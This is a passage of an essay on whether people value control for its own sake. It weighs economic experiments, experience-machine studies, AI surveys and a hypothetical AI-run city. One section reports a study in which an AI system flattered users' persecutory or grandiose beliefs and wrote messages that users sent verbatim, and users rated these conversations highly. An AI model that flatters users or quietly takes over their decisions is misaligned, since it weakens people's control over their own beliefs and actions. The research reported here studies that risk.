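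A city could take a more modest step to preserve its ability to regain control, by running one district without the planning system for a week each year. If it had ten districts of equal size, this would affect about 0.2 per cent of its annual service. The council would find out which skills had been lost while someone could still teach them. It would learn less about the banks and the power grid, which serve all the districts at once. Residents of the chosen district might face late trams and long queues, and in most years their only benefit would be knowing that they could still manage without the system.

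## Do people value control for its own sake?

Some residents would accept a week of late trams just to know that their district could manage without the planning system, while others would consider the week wasted. According to the authorship argument, the first group has a point, because directing one's own life has value apart from its results. It is hard to test whether people actually want control for that reason, because those who keep control usually also expect better results. A driver who won't let her brother take the wheel may love driving or may think he drives badly.

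### Paying to decide for oneself

Economists have tried to separate these motives by putting a price on control. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler's *The Control Premium* (2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. According to a 2012 version of the paper, each participant looked briefly at her own quiz questions and her partner's, and estimated how likely each of them was to get each question right. She then chose ten times between winning $20 if she answered one of her questions correctly and winning $20 if her partner answered one of his correctly.

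Someone who cared only about money would always back the answer she thought more likely to be right. Given what the participants believed, this would have meant betting on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the choices, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. According to the published paper, the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings from the bets to bet on herself. Overconfidence can't explain that, because anyone who overrated her skill at puzzles would already have done so when estimating her chances.

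The 2012 version puts the average premium at between $0.62 and $1.19. With a prize of $20, that equals three to six percentage points of probability. A participant with an average premium would bet on herself if she had a 50 per cent chance and her partner had 52, but not if he had 60. But the most common premium was zero, and some participants preferred to depend on their partner.

People also know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so they might simply dislike betting on someone they know little about. To test this, the researchers gave some participants the partner's own estimate, his score on an earlier quiz, and the share of previous participants who had answered the question correctly. They found little evidence that this information reduced the premium.

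In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied decisions that affected two people. One of them, the principal, began with the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost her money but made success more likely. She could hand this right to the other person, the agent, who would then make both choices and pay for the effort. She had to state the minimum effort she would require from him to let him decide.

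At that level, keeping the right to decide and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her. The researchers later presented the two options as plain lotteries, with the same chances and payoffs but nothing to decide, and measured how much money each was worth to her. If she had cared only about money, the two would have been worth the same. On average, the lottery that came from delegating was worth about 17 per cent more. A principal with that premium who valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 francs would delegate only if the lottery from delegating was worth about 117.

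The two experiments measured somewhat different things. The quiz-takers paid to have their earnings depend on their own answers, which is close to authorship. The principals were deciding for somebody else as well as themselves, and some may have enjoyed the authority. They also started with the right to decide, so part of the 17 per cent may have been reluctance to give up something they already had.

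Still, both results suggest that many people place a moderate value on control beyond what it earns them. Nobody has shown that the same percentages would apply to a whole standard of living. If they did, a planning system that made residents a fifth better off would be worth more to the average person than the control she lost. But people might pay 15 per cent of a few dollars to answer their own quiz question and still refuse any sum to let someone else choose whom they marry.

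People may also settle for very little control. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly affect the result. This makes it easier to design a planning system that people will accept. But if moving a tram stop by fifty metres is enough to make residents feel that they took part, a city could satisfy their wish for control while leaving them almost none.

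### The experience machine

Philosophers usually approach the same question through a thought experiment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone plugged into it would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If he was right, something matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside.

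Felipe De Brigard suspected that people might instead be refusing because they prefer the life they already have. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives. When he told them that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he said nothing about their real life, 46 per cent did. When he told them that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent still chose to stay.

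The prison case shows only that there are limits to what people will endure to live in reality. The Monaco case is more informative, because real life there came with a great deal of money and half the students still turned it down. Perhaps they didn't want to lose their family and friends, even if these were simulated.

Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove this bias. When he gave people a scenario close to Nozick's, 84 per cent refused the machine. He then asked people to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half her life in a machine and half outside it, so that neither option was the life she was used to. They split fairly evenly. This suggests that a good part of the usual refusal comes from attachment to the status quo, or from worries such as whether the machine would break down. But a large minority still chose reality for the stranger, so the tests don't show that people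 care only about experiences.

The experience machine is also an awkward test of whether people value control, because it takes away both control and contact with reality. The city's residents still live in the real world. Nozick described something closer to their situation, a "result machine" that would bring about in the world whatever a person would have brought about herself. Someone who wanted to do things herself would object to both machines, while someone who only hated being deceived would have no objection to the result machine. The studies by De Brigard and Weijers don't show how many people hold each view.

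### How much control people want over AI

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans about AI more directly. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports its June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. In that survey, 57 per cent said they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives, and only 13 per cent said they had a great deal or quite a bit. A year later Pew asked 3,488 adults a similar question about healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) gives the results. The table shows percentages.

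| Control or say over AI in | Want more | Comfortable with what they have | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own lives, 2024 | 55 | 19 | 26 |
| Their own lives, 2025 | 61 | 17 | 21 |
| Their healthcare, 2026 | 63 | 21 | 16 |

People can want more control and still want AI's help. In the 2025 survey, 73 per cent would let AI help with their daily activities at least a little, though only 13 per cent would let it help a lot. People seem to feel much the same about medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks but largely wanted a person to review what it did.

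These answers fit the idea that people value control for its own sake, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that people want control because they don't trust AI to get good results. In the 2025 survey, 57 per cent of people rated the risks of AI to society as high. Someone who expects an AI system to misread her scan has good reason to want a say, even if she would give it up to a system she trusted. Researchers could separate the two motives by telling half the respondents to assume that AI leads to better health whether or not patients have a say. If those respondents still wanted more control, they would have some reason other than better results.

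Fewer surveys cover control over where society is going. In October 2026, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported a poll in which eight in ten American adults thought their government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. This is strong support for collective control, but most respondents were probably thinking of AI systems that could harm people, rather than a well-run city that nobody can explain. A truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) brought up the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

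### How experts rate the loss of agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others said, and can then change their own ratings.

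The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, both if the world carries on as usual and if it takes practical precautions. Examples of the highest level, catastrophic harm, are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

The experts expected five risks to be the most severe if things carried on as usual: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Loss of agency was not among them. Even with precautions, the experts on average gave all 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Only five risks exceeded 10 per cent, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its average estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent.

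That is a high figure for any five-year period. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the numbers summarise expert beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. The experts also rated the harm that losing agency might do, not whether losing it is bad in itself. If the residents of a comfortable city slowly stopped steering it, the result might score low on deaths and financial losses, and five years is probably too short for that to happen.

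### When people like what disempowers them

People's use of AI can differ from their survey answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI system Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could weaken a person's control over their own beliefs, values or actions.

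In some conversations the system emphatically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them, or who had grandiose views of themselves. In others it gave firm moral verdicts on people who weren't there to respond, or wrote whole personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. If a woman asks the system what to say to her sister after a quarrel and sends its reply unchanged, she has handed over one of the decisions that people seemed least likely to give up.

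Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. They were considerably more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle, and disempowerment potential became more common over time. Even at a rate below one in a thousand, a service that handled ten million conversations a day could have thousands of severe cases daily.

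Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues cautiously suggest that what people like in the short term may conflict with their long-term power to run their own lives. Developers who train later systems to earn high ratings could unintentionally make such conversations more common, much as the planning system drove out the unhappy residents while raising average satisfaction.

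The study measured how a conversation might affect someone, but didn't follow people to see what happened. For example, a shy man who copies a message to his landlord may learn to write the next one himself. The ratings also don't show that users wanted to lose control. They may have liked being agreed with, or been relieved to have the letter finished, without thinking about control at all. Even so, the ratings are a poor guide to whether people are keeping their agency.

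### From what people prefer to what matters

These findings can't show that control is valuable in itself. People pay for lottery tickets and horoscopes, so their willingness to pay for control doesn't prove that it is worth having. Control could also be valuable even if everyone sold it cheaply, since people can undervalue a thing until they lose it. Preferences matter more directly to a welfarist who thinks that living well means getting what one wants. On that view, a quiz-taker who pays a dollar to rely on her own answer may have spent the dollar well.

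The findings also bear on non-welfarist arguments, because much of the case for control depends on thought experiments. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that tops up a woman's earnings, and Vredenburgh imagines a just society that nobody can explain. Both rely on readers feeling that something is wrong. De Brigard's and Weijers's results give some reason to check whether that feeling is about control or about unfamiliarity. A reader could imagine having lived in Vredenburgh's society all her life, and ask whether she would give up any of its justice for institutions she could explain.

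A larger limitation of these studies is that they tested control over individual decisions, whereas people steer a civilisation together. The quiz-takers were betting $20 on their own answers. A resident who votes on the harbour line has one vote among many thousands, and people may feel quite differently about a share in a decision than about a decision of their own. In an experiment like Bartling and colleagues', teams that agreed easily valued keeping the right to decide much less than individuals did, and often put no measurable value on it. Teams that disagreed valued it very highly. A city contains both kinds of group, so multiplying the average quiz-taker's premium by the number of residents wouldn't show how much its people value self-government.

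### Why later approval is weak evidence of consent

A city could try handing over its planning, then ask residents twenty years later whether they were glad. If 90 per cent said yes, that would be good news, but it would be weak evidence that they had consented to losing control.

Consent has to come before the thing it permits. A patient who wakes up pleased with an operation nobody asked her about hasn't consented to it. Consent also requires being able to refuse. If switching the system off would close the hospitals that night, residents might vote to keep it just to have hospitals, even if they hated everything else about it.

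Attachment to the status quo makes the difficulty worse. It weakens the evidence from people who refuse the experience machine today, and it would equally weaken the evidence from people who had grown used to AI running their city. Defenders of the handover can't dismiss the residents' earlier reluctance as bias and then treat their later contentment as considered judgment. The AI systems would also have spent twenty years advising the residents and shaping what they wanted. If users already give higher ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them, the residents' approval could rise while their control declined.

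People can also use AI without approving of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots, while 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years and only 16 per cent expected it to be good. A student may use a chatbot because everyone else in her class does, and still wish that nobody had one.

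Later approval still has some value. People who have lived both ways know something that nobody could have known beforehand, and many are glad of changes they once dreaded. Their approval is better evidence if they remember the alternative and could return to it without too much hardship. Residents who voted to switch the planning system back on just after their district's week without it would at least know what they were choosing. Their grandchildren might vote the same way with much less understanding of the choice.
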